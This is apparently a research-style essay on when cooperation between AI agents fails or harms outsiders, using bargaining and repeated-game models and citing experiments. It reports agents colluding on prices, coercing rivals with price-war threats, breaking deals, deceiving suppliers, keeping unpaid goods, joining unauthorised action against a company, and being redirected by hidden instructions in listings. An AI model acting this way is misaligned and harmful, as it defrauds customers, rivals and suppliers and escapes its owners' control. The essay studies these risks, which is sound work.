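At s = 0.9 the studio's outside option is 2.3, which is more than the 2 it would get from a plain swap. But the courier's agent expects only 0.1 if the studio's agent attacks, so it would still gain by adding a payment of 0.5 to the slot. The studio then gets 2.5 and the courier 1.5. If break-ins always worked and cost nothing, the studio would need at least 3 of the 4 units that the swap produces, leaving the courier at most 1. So a growing lead first changes the terms of the deal. The studio's agent loses its reason to deal when it can take the payment too, because an offer to pay from an account it can empty is worth nothing to it.

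The theorem by Tewolde and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because a break-in is not one of the moves in the swap.

### When the balance of power is about to shift

The condition must also hold at every later date. Suppose agents A and B compete for a prize of 10 in each of two periods. A would win a fight now with probability 0.7, but B is improving quickly, so A would win a later fight with probability only 0.1. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 1, and the winner of a fight now takes both prizes.

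- Fighting now gives A 0.7 × 20 − 1 = 13.
- If A waits, B can secure 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 in the second period by fighting, so it will hand over at most 2. Even if B gives up the whole first prize, A gets no more than 10 + 2 = 12.

So A attacks, although the fight destroys 2 units and leaves B expecting only 5. Both would do better if A got 14 over the two periods and B got 6. But B would then have to hand over 4 in the second period and keep 6, when it could get 8 by fighting. A can see this in advance. The attacker here is the agent about to become the weaker one, so the danger to a cooperative scheme may come from an established agent whose rival is due for an upgrade.

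*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives the general condition. Peace fails when the amount that the rising side can secure for itself grows by more than the *bargaining surplus*, which is the total minus what each side could get by fighting. In the example, B's amount grows by 3, from 5 to 8, which is more than the surplus of 20 − 13 − 5 = 2. If A still had a 0.2 chance of winning later, B's amount would grow by only 2, to 7, and peace would just be possible.

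Better information doesn't solve this problem. Powell gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, whose leaders were at first unsure how much Hitler wanted. As they learned more, they became more willing to fight, because they concluded that he wanted more than they would give him. Agents that read each other's code could clear up many doubts, but this wouldn't stop A, which already knows the odds exactly and attacks because of them.

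Concessions can shift power as well. If the courier's agent uses the studio's computing hour to get better at breaking into systems, each swap weakens the studio's position in the next one. Powell finds that the two sides can still avoid a fight if each concession only slightly changes the odds of winning one. When a fight destroys a fraction d of what is at stake, a single concession has to move those odds by at least d/(1 − d) to make a fight certain. If d is one-tenth, that is about 11 percentage points. Transferring power in small instalments is therefore safer than doing it all at once.

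*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post, argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as advanced AI approaches. This concern depends on how fast the balance of power could shift. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which an early lead in AI speeds up the development of even better systems.

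### What could make a promise believable

A court or platform could force B to hand over the 4 units it promised. If A gets nothing when enforcement fails, A will wait only if enforcement succeeds at least three times in four. The enforcer must also be able to overrule B in the second period, when B is strongest. A marketplace can do that to an agent whose deposit it holds, but no comparable authority exists over rival states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that the superpowers took decades to develop procedures for managing the risk of nuclear war, and that equivalents for AI more advanced than people are still lacking.

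B could instead pay A in advance. A would get the whole first prize plus at least 3 more from B's other resources, and B would keep up to 7, which is more than the 5 it expects from a fight. B would need savings or a lender who trusts it to repay once it is much stronger. A could also take the payment and attack anyway, so a third party would have to hold it until A's opportunity had passed.

The remaining possibility is to limit B's growth. B could keep improving as long as A retained a 0.2 chance of winning, but somebody would have to measure both agents' strength and rule out hidden development. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* discusses using mechanisms built into AI hardware to support two kinds of assurance. The first would guarantee that AI development leaves the balance of power among major states roughly unchanged. The second would let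 the balance shift but protect each state's sovereignty, especially its nuclear deterrent. In the example, the second kind would reduce what B could seize without restricting how strong it became. Hardware checks would be imperfect for either kind, since a better algorithm could make B stronger on the same chips.

### How unequal agents bargain

Experiments so far test a milder inequality, in which one agent bargains better than another but can't take anything by force. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had pairs of language models haggle over real cars, electronics and properties for up to 30 rounds. The seller's agent knew an estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget. The researchers treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared its deals with three weaker models against its deals with itself:

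| Weaker model | Price when it sells | Price when it buys | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −14.1% | +2.1% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −7.6% | +2.1% | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −6.9% | +1.1% | 4.8% | 2.1% |

The price comparison rests on 39 negotiations that every pairing completed. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so properties must dominate the average. The last two columns, which cover all the opponents each model met, matter more for the participation condition. A weak agent sometimes accepts a deal that its owner would have been better off refusing, so an agent's decision to join a scheme doesn't prove that the scheme benefits its owner. DeepSeek-R1 broke its limits in only 1.7 per cent of cases as a buyer and 0.5 per cent as a seller. Some budgets were deliberately set too low for any sensible deal, which probably raised all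 these rates.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents traded without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two, each agent had an even chance of using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Employees later exchanged the goods from one of the all-Opus runs, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

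In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Across all four runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. But people rated the fairness of deals almost identically, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 is fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results of their Haiku run. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and Anthropic notes that it did not make the market especially competitive, so a commercial market could produce larger gaps.

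In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft researchers built a larger but entirely simulated market. Agents for up to 100 customers looked for restaurants or building contractors among 300 businesses, each with its own agent. When the software showed them the three best matches, the better models came close to the highest possible benefit for customers. They did worse with an ordinary search, and going from three results to a hundred cut the benefit further, by 4 per cent for GPT-4o and 65 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.

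Bansal and colleagues also had some businesses cheat. Hidden instructions in a business's description often redirected all payments from GPT-4o and two small open models to that business, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. This is closer to taking money than to bargaining for it, and it worked mainly against weaker agents. Every model, strong or weak, favoured the business that made the first proposal, choosing it 60 to 100 per cent of the time and usually 10 to 30 times as often as the business that made the third. A business could therefore gain more by answering quickly than by improving its food.

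Agents may not use an outside option the way the theory predicts. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) varied how good each side's alternatives were and how much time pressure it faced. The models mostly ignored this leverage, and conceded more when they were in the stronger position. Similarly, *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that agents often worked out their partner's preferences early but did not reliably profit from knowing them. The advantage of stronger models in these markets may therefore come mainly from steadier haggling and fewer mistakes, and little from threats to walk away. That is mildly reassuring, but I don't expect it to last if developers start training agents on their negotiating results.

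More capable agents also waste less of the possible joint gain. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which simulates supply-chain bargaining with private information, the most capable models achieved 98.9 per cent of that gain and the least capable 91.0 per cent. A strong agent may still prefer a weak partner if it can take a large enough share of the smaller total.

### Why a strong agent might still join

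A strong agent may need what others will produce in the future. With a continuation probability of 0.8, the studio's agent expects 10 from honest swaps and at most 7 from a single theft followed by a boycott, as under grim trigger. If it can steal in every round, it expects 15, provided the courier stays in business. Dependence on shared payment systems, cloud services or suppliers restrains an agent only while it cannot seize or replace them, and both become easier as it gets more capable.

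Weaker agents can also defend each other. Suppose an agent's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength in a fight. An agent of strength 6 beats a single agent of strength 2 three times in four, so a fight over a prize of 10 is worth 6.5 to it after subtracting its losses from fighting. Against three such agents together, it wins half the time and the fight is worth only 4. But each of the three would rather leave the defending to the other two, which is the second-order problem. The strong agent can also offer one of them a share of the prize to change sides. If all three run the same model, a single flaw could make them all fail at once.

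Doubt about who is stronger can help too. Suppose neither A nor B knows whether B's improvement will succeed, and A's later chance of winning stays at 0.7 if it fails. The most that peace can offer A is then 18 − 6u, where u is the probability of success, so a peaceful deal is possible unless u is above five-sixths. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) reaches a similar view about states, examining how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to trample them. According to the paper, this is hardest when rivals are very confident that the United States would gain such a lead and want to use it, and measures that demonstrate restraint are likely to be more effective under more realistic uncertainty. In Fearon's model, however, uncertainty was also what led the stronger side to risk a fight.

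For commercial agents, the most convincing reply is that the law binds their owners. An agent that can break into any booking system still works for a studio that can be fined. If the break-in always succeeds, it is worth 2.5 to the studio after costs, so an expected penalty above 0.5 makes the honest swap better again. With a 50 per cent chance of tracing the attack, a fine of just over 1 is enough. Deterrence requires an agent identity that can be traced to a person or company within a court's reach. It fails if the agent is good at hiding its tracks, if the damage exceeds what the owner can pay, or if the owner is a state.

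### Whether developers would accept the rules

Developers also need a reason to take part. In Magentic Marketplace, agents were biased towards the first proposals they received. A platform could hold all proposals for a minute and release them together, which would help customers but take away the advantage of the developer with the fastest agents. Suppose that without this rule the faster of two developers earns 2.6 and the slower earns 1, while with it each earns 2. A developer that thinks it will be the faster one with probability x expects to earn 1 + 1.6x without the rule, so it accepts the rule only if x is at most 62.5 per cent. Two developers that know they are evenly matched should both accept. But if each is 65 per cent sure that it will be faster, both refuse, even though their estimates can't both be right. Such rules are therefore easiest to adopt before anyone knows who will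 lead.

Once the leader is known, someone has to give it a reason to accept the rule. A large platform can do so by making acceptance a condition of entry, because a developer that refuses then loses the platform's customers. The same incentive leads firms to adopt a common standard, and it is weakest for a developer that owns a marketplace itself.

Pressure from users may not help much, since the people in Project Deal who got worse prices mostly didn't notice. A platform could publish the prices each model gets. The leading developer might welcome that because the figures would advertise its product, but it would have reason to resist a rule that gave both sides of a deal equally good agents.

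Limits on how strong an agent may become are much harder to accept than limits on how it may trade. A developer that complies while a rival secretly doesn't is in A's position, about to fall behind in strength, so it would want proof of the rival's compliance first. A platform can check when a proposal arrived, but the hardware checks that might provide proof of compliance have mostly not been implemented. The case for premise 4 is therefore reasonably good for trading agents with identifiable owners, but weak for developers or states racing for a decisive lead.

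## When cooperation between AI systems harms others

Two sellers who both keep their prices high are cooperating with each other, but their customers pay more. Premise 5, that cooperation between AI systems does not come at others' expense, can therefore be false even if every other premise is true.

Price-fixing of this kind is *collusion*. Unlike plain coordination, such as robots passing each other on the right, it leaves outsiders worse off. Dafoe and colleagues discuss two related harms. *Exclusion* happens when agents that cooperate well harm those they leave out, as when reputation systems on hidden marketplaces help criminals trust one another. *Coercion* is trying to get something from another agent through threats or force. The two sellers would exclude a third by barring it from their shared delivery network, and would coerce it by threatening a price war unless it raised its prices.

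Cooperation between AI systems can also harm others in ways that don't involve prices. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that many of the agents in a July test had joined in unauthorised action against an outside company.

### The sellers' game with buyers added

Suppose two sellers face the same payoffs as the courier's agent and the studio's agent, where cooperating means keeping the price high and defecting means undercutting. The buyers make no move, but the outcome affects them:

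| | Sellers | Buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both keep prices high** | 2, 2 | 0 | 4 |
| **One undercuts** | 3, 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| **Both charge low prices** | 1, 1 | 3 | 5 |

When the sellers move from low prices to high ones, they gain 2 between them and the buyers lose 3. The difference of 1 is the value of sales that no longer happen, because some buyers would pay more than the item costs to supply but less than the high price.

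Repetition, contracts and reputation sustain price-fixing between sellers under the same conditions in which they sustain honest trade, except that the agent punished is the one that lowers its price. A mechanism that responds only to what the sellers do and earn treats price-fixing the same as honest trade, because both have the same structure of actions and payoffs.

The CoopEval results mostly support this. Contracts worked nearly as well in the pricing game, where sellers gained at their customers' expense, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Records of a partner's past actions hardly helped the sellers, but they also did little in the public goods game, where cooperation harmed nobody. The agents therefore probably found records hard to use in both games, which would explain the result without records being any less suited to harmful cooperation.

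### What pricing agents do in experiments

Economists first studied this with simpler programs. Calvano and colleagues (2020) had programs set prices by Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of what each action will eventually earn in each situation. As Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) recount in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, the programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish a price cut with cuts of their own that faded over several rounds, although nobody had instructed the programs to do so. But these programs need long and costly training, and a competitor can easily exploit them, so many economists doubted that firms would use them.

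Other learning algorithms often end up competing. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven algorithms in all 28 possible combinations, in a market where two sellers offer identical goods and the cheaper one takes every sale. After 10 million rounds, 25 of the 28 markets had settled near the competitive price. But when neither algorithm used its rival's prices to learn, settling took a median of 600,000 rounds. At one price change an hour, that is about 68 years, so the prices charged before then would matter more to customers than the final price.

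Language models don't need this training. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents compete for 300 rounds to sell similar but not identical products. Each agent saw both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds along with its own sales and profits, and wrote notes to itself for the next round. The agents could not communicate, and their prompts asked for long-run profit without mentioning collusion or saying that the rival was a machine.

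The researchers ran the game 21 times with each of two prompts. One repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The other pointed out that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts, and with the first they were higher still, with profits close to those of a monopoly. The averages below cover the last 50 rounds:

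| | Price | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive level | 1.47 | 22.29 |
| GPT-4, told that lower prices sell more | 1.69 | 28.62 |
| The same, also told to prefer earlier profit | 1.69 | 28.25 |
| GPT-5.2 (2026), told to protect profitability | 1.79 | 27.19 |
| Monopoly level | 1.92 | 33.75 |

The result in the third row fits poorly with the theory of repeated games. An agent that cares less about the future should be harder to deter from undercutting, yet the instruction barely changed the price. Changing δ also had little effect on the models in CoopEval.

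To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the games and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price rose by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup, and sentences about undercutting lowered it by about as much. The agents also punished each other's price cuts, though mildly. With the first prompt, a cut of 1 by one seller was associated with a cut of about 0.10 by its rival in the next round. The high prices may therefore owe as much to agents' reluctance to try lower ones as to any real threat of retaliation. Some agents even charged more than the monopoly price, which a well-run cartel would not do.

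Collusion between AI agents can harm auctioneers as well as customers. Fish and colleagues had pairs of agents bid for an item that both valued equally. A prompt stressing that lower bids bring higher profits led the agents to bid well below that value. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that agents selling several products divided the market between them, although they were not told to and could not communicate directly.

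How a firm sets up its agent can matter as much as the model. Bichler and colleagues found that agents that set one price per round and could see rivals' full price history sustained high prices, even when their goods were identical. Other agents used a summary of past results to choose, every 25 rounds, a range of prices and the probability of charging each. These agents moved towards competitive prices when they played each other. In markets that mixed the two kinds of agent, one agent sometimes posted a high price and the other learned to price just below it, even when it couldn't see its rival's price. The first agent occasionally cut its price to win some sales, then raised it again.

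### Cartels in a simulated business

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a richer simulation called *Vending-Bench 2*. A model manages a vending machine for a simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other.

Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 began coordinating prices once they learned they would compete, Vending Times reported in *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which cost them $1.50 a bottle, for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and GPT-5.6 Sol immediately charged $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it matched the price the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol then asked the simulated management to punish Opus 5.

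A cartel member can earn more by undercutting the others. If three sellers split the customers equally at $2.15, each earns about 22 cents per customer who buys a drink in the market, while a seller that takes every customer at $2.14 earns 64 cents. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six runs, but it broke 11 agreements, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 also combined collusion with coercion by offering rivals wholesale discounts if they kept to retail prices that suited it and threatening a price war if they refused.

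Management accepted complaints but never acted on them, so nobody enforced these cartels' agreements. A platform that offered enforceable contracts would have provided that enforcement.

Models differ a great deal, even when they come from the same company. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel to fix prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that its successor declined some unethical actions, apparently to avoid penalties, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons. In other business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. By September, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude in four Arena games, but Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol, which won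 three of the four games, kept goods it hadn't paid for.

These are small samples with changing opponents. Andon Labs acknowledged that the models knew they were in a simulation, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* cautions that the result doesn't prove how a model would behave in a live business. Still, the runs show that current models can propose a cartel unprompted, and that the behavior can return in a new release.

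### Whether real markets would look like this

Fish and colleagues think the risk is practical because language models avoid the obstacles that held back earlier pricing programs. They cite evidence that the share of pricing jobs involving AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010, and that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative pricing tools. Prices also stayed above the competitive level when Fish and colleagues added random changes in demand, made one product better than the other, or gave the sellers different prompts.

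Higher markups are weak evidence of collusion, though, because a better pricing tool can raise them by finding what customers will pay. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market is simple and covers one fixed time horizon. Many real markets also have more sellers. If the cheapest seller takes every sale and tied sellers split sales equally, grim trigger can sustain collusion among n sellers only if δ is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.9 for ten. Agents that change prices every minute could have a δ above 0.9, but a mistaken price cut, which would end the collusion, is more likely among ten sellers than among two.

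In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, language-model agents earned more than algorithms that learn only from their own profits, which gives sellers a reason to switch to the agents. But some reasonable ways of running the agents led to competitive prices, and nobody seems to have established which set-ups firms use. The experiments give good reason for concern about markets with two or three sellers that watch each other's prices closely, but they don't show how common the problem is or will become.

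### Skills that serve both purposes

In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues warned that understanding another agent helps in finding its weaknesses, and that an agent able to make credible promises can also make credible threats. Cooperation often relies on punishment, and competition between groups is one of the best ways to learn to cooperate, so developers may find it hard to train cooperative skills without also training harmful ones.

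They nevertheless hypothesized that large, widely shared improvements in cooperative skill are beneficial on the whole. By definition, cooperation benefits those who take part. Equal gains in coercive skill should largely cancel out, much as two chess players who both train keep roughly the same odds against each other. And in both biological and cultural history, larger cooperative groups seem to have outdone smaller parasitic ones.

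The sellers' game is a counterexample to the first argument, since the outsiders lose more than the participants gain. The second argument depends on the gains being equal, which is doubtful when some users have much stronger agents than others. The historical argument is suggestive, but it covers changes over a very long time, and a cartel's customers need protection sooner.

Dafoe and colleagues also looked for tools that favour cooperation over coercion. They suggested agreements that bind several parties instead of one, and messages that a recipient can ignore. Both help against coercion because the potential victim is involved and can refuse, but they don't help against collusion, where the victims are left out. If two sellers sign a price-fixing contract, the buyers aren't party to it and don't see the sellers' messages, so they have no chance to refuse.

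### Remedies and their costs

A remedy has to bring in information about people outside the game, most directly by having an agent represent them. If the buyers' agent can only bargain, it will pay up to 3 to keep prices low, and the sellers will accept anything above 2. Prices stay low, but the buyers keep less than 1 of the 3 they would have had under competition. If the agent can veto the sellers' agreement, the sellers would have to offer the buyers at least 3 to gain 2, so they drop the plan.

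Giving too many outsiders a veto is dangerous. Suppose the honest swap between courier and studio raises the two firms' total by 2 but takes business worth 0.5 from a rival courier. With a veto, the rival could block the swap or demand most of the gain. Ordinary competition also harms rivals, so somebody has to decide which losses justify a veto. A platform that takes a percentage of each sale may not be neutral in deciding this, because high prices can raise its income.

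Tewolde says that evaluations should examine who gains from cooperation and who loses, and that a mechanism may enable cooperation while introducing unacceptable risks. He proposes recording these trade-offs on "mechanism cards". A card for contracts could state that the guarantee covers only those who sign, and list the high prices in CoopEval's pricing game as an observed failure. He says work is ongoing on whether mechanisms can support useful cooperation without also helping collusion. Would-be colluders could also use the cards to find which mechanism works best, and a platform that profits from high prices has a reason to leave the losses out.

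Public records of prices help customers compare offers and help authorities find cartels, but they also help colluding sellers catch anyone who undercuts them. A platform could weaken the threat of punishment by delaying when sellers see these records, although at δ = 0.999 the delay would have to be nearly 700 rounds. The delay would also weaken deterrence in honest swaps, and sellers can often infer a price cut from their own sales, as Opus 5 did when its water stopped selling. Giving full records only to an independent auditor avoids some of these problems, if everyone trusts the auditor with them.

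*Competition rules.* At δ = 0.8, each seller expects to gain 5 from lasting high prices. If an authority catches one cartel in five, it needs a fine above 25 per seller to deter them. Proof is harder to obtain, because agents that never communicate may leave no agreement to find. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" for their results because of its legal connotations. Fish and colleagues point out that merchants could all act in good faith, and even ask a chatbot whether it would collude and get a reassuring answer, while their agents keep prices high. They quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who said that blaming the model does not count as compliance.

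Banning particular instructions would probably achieve little, since innocent-looking phrases changed the prices agents set in Fish and colleagues' experiment. Authorities could require firms to test the complete set-up, including the history an agent sees and how often it sets prices. That would be expensive, and an agent that avoids cartels only because of the penalties may behave better in the test than in the market. Penalising firms for high prices alone would punish sellers whose costs had risen.

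Closing the email system in Vending-Bench would have prevented the explicit cartels, but also honest deals and warnings about fraud. Agents can also reach high prices without exchanging messages, as Fish and colleagues' agents did. A platform could instead keep the channel open and store the messages for an auditor, though this would give users less privacy.

So premise 5 doesn't hold for cooperation mechanisms in general, but a platform can make some of them more selective. Contracts and mediators need somebody to carry them out, and a platform can refuse to carry out terms that fix what either party charges its customers. It can identify such terms without estimating anyone's losses. This rule would miss some harmful deals, since Opus 5's conditional discounts could pass for an ordinary supply agreement, and it might block a harmless clause such as a maximum resale price. Repeated interaction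 is much harder to control, because two sellers that meet every day and can detect each other's price cuts don't need the platform to enforce anything.
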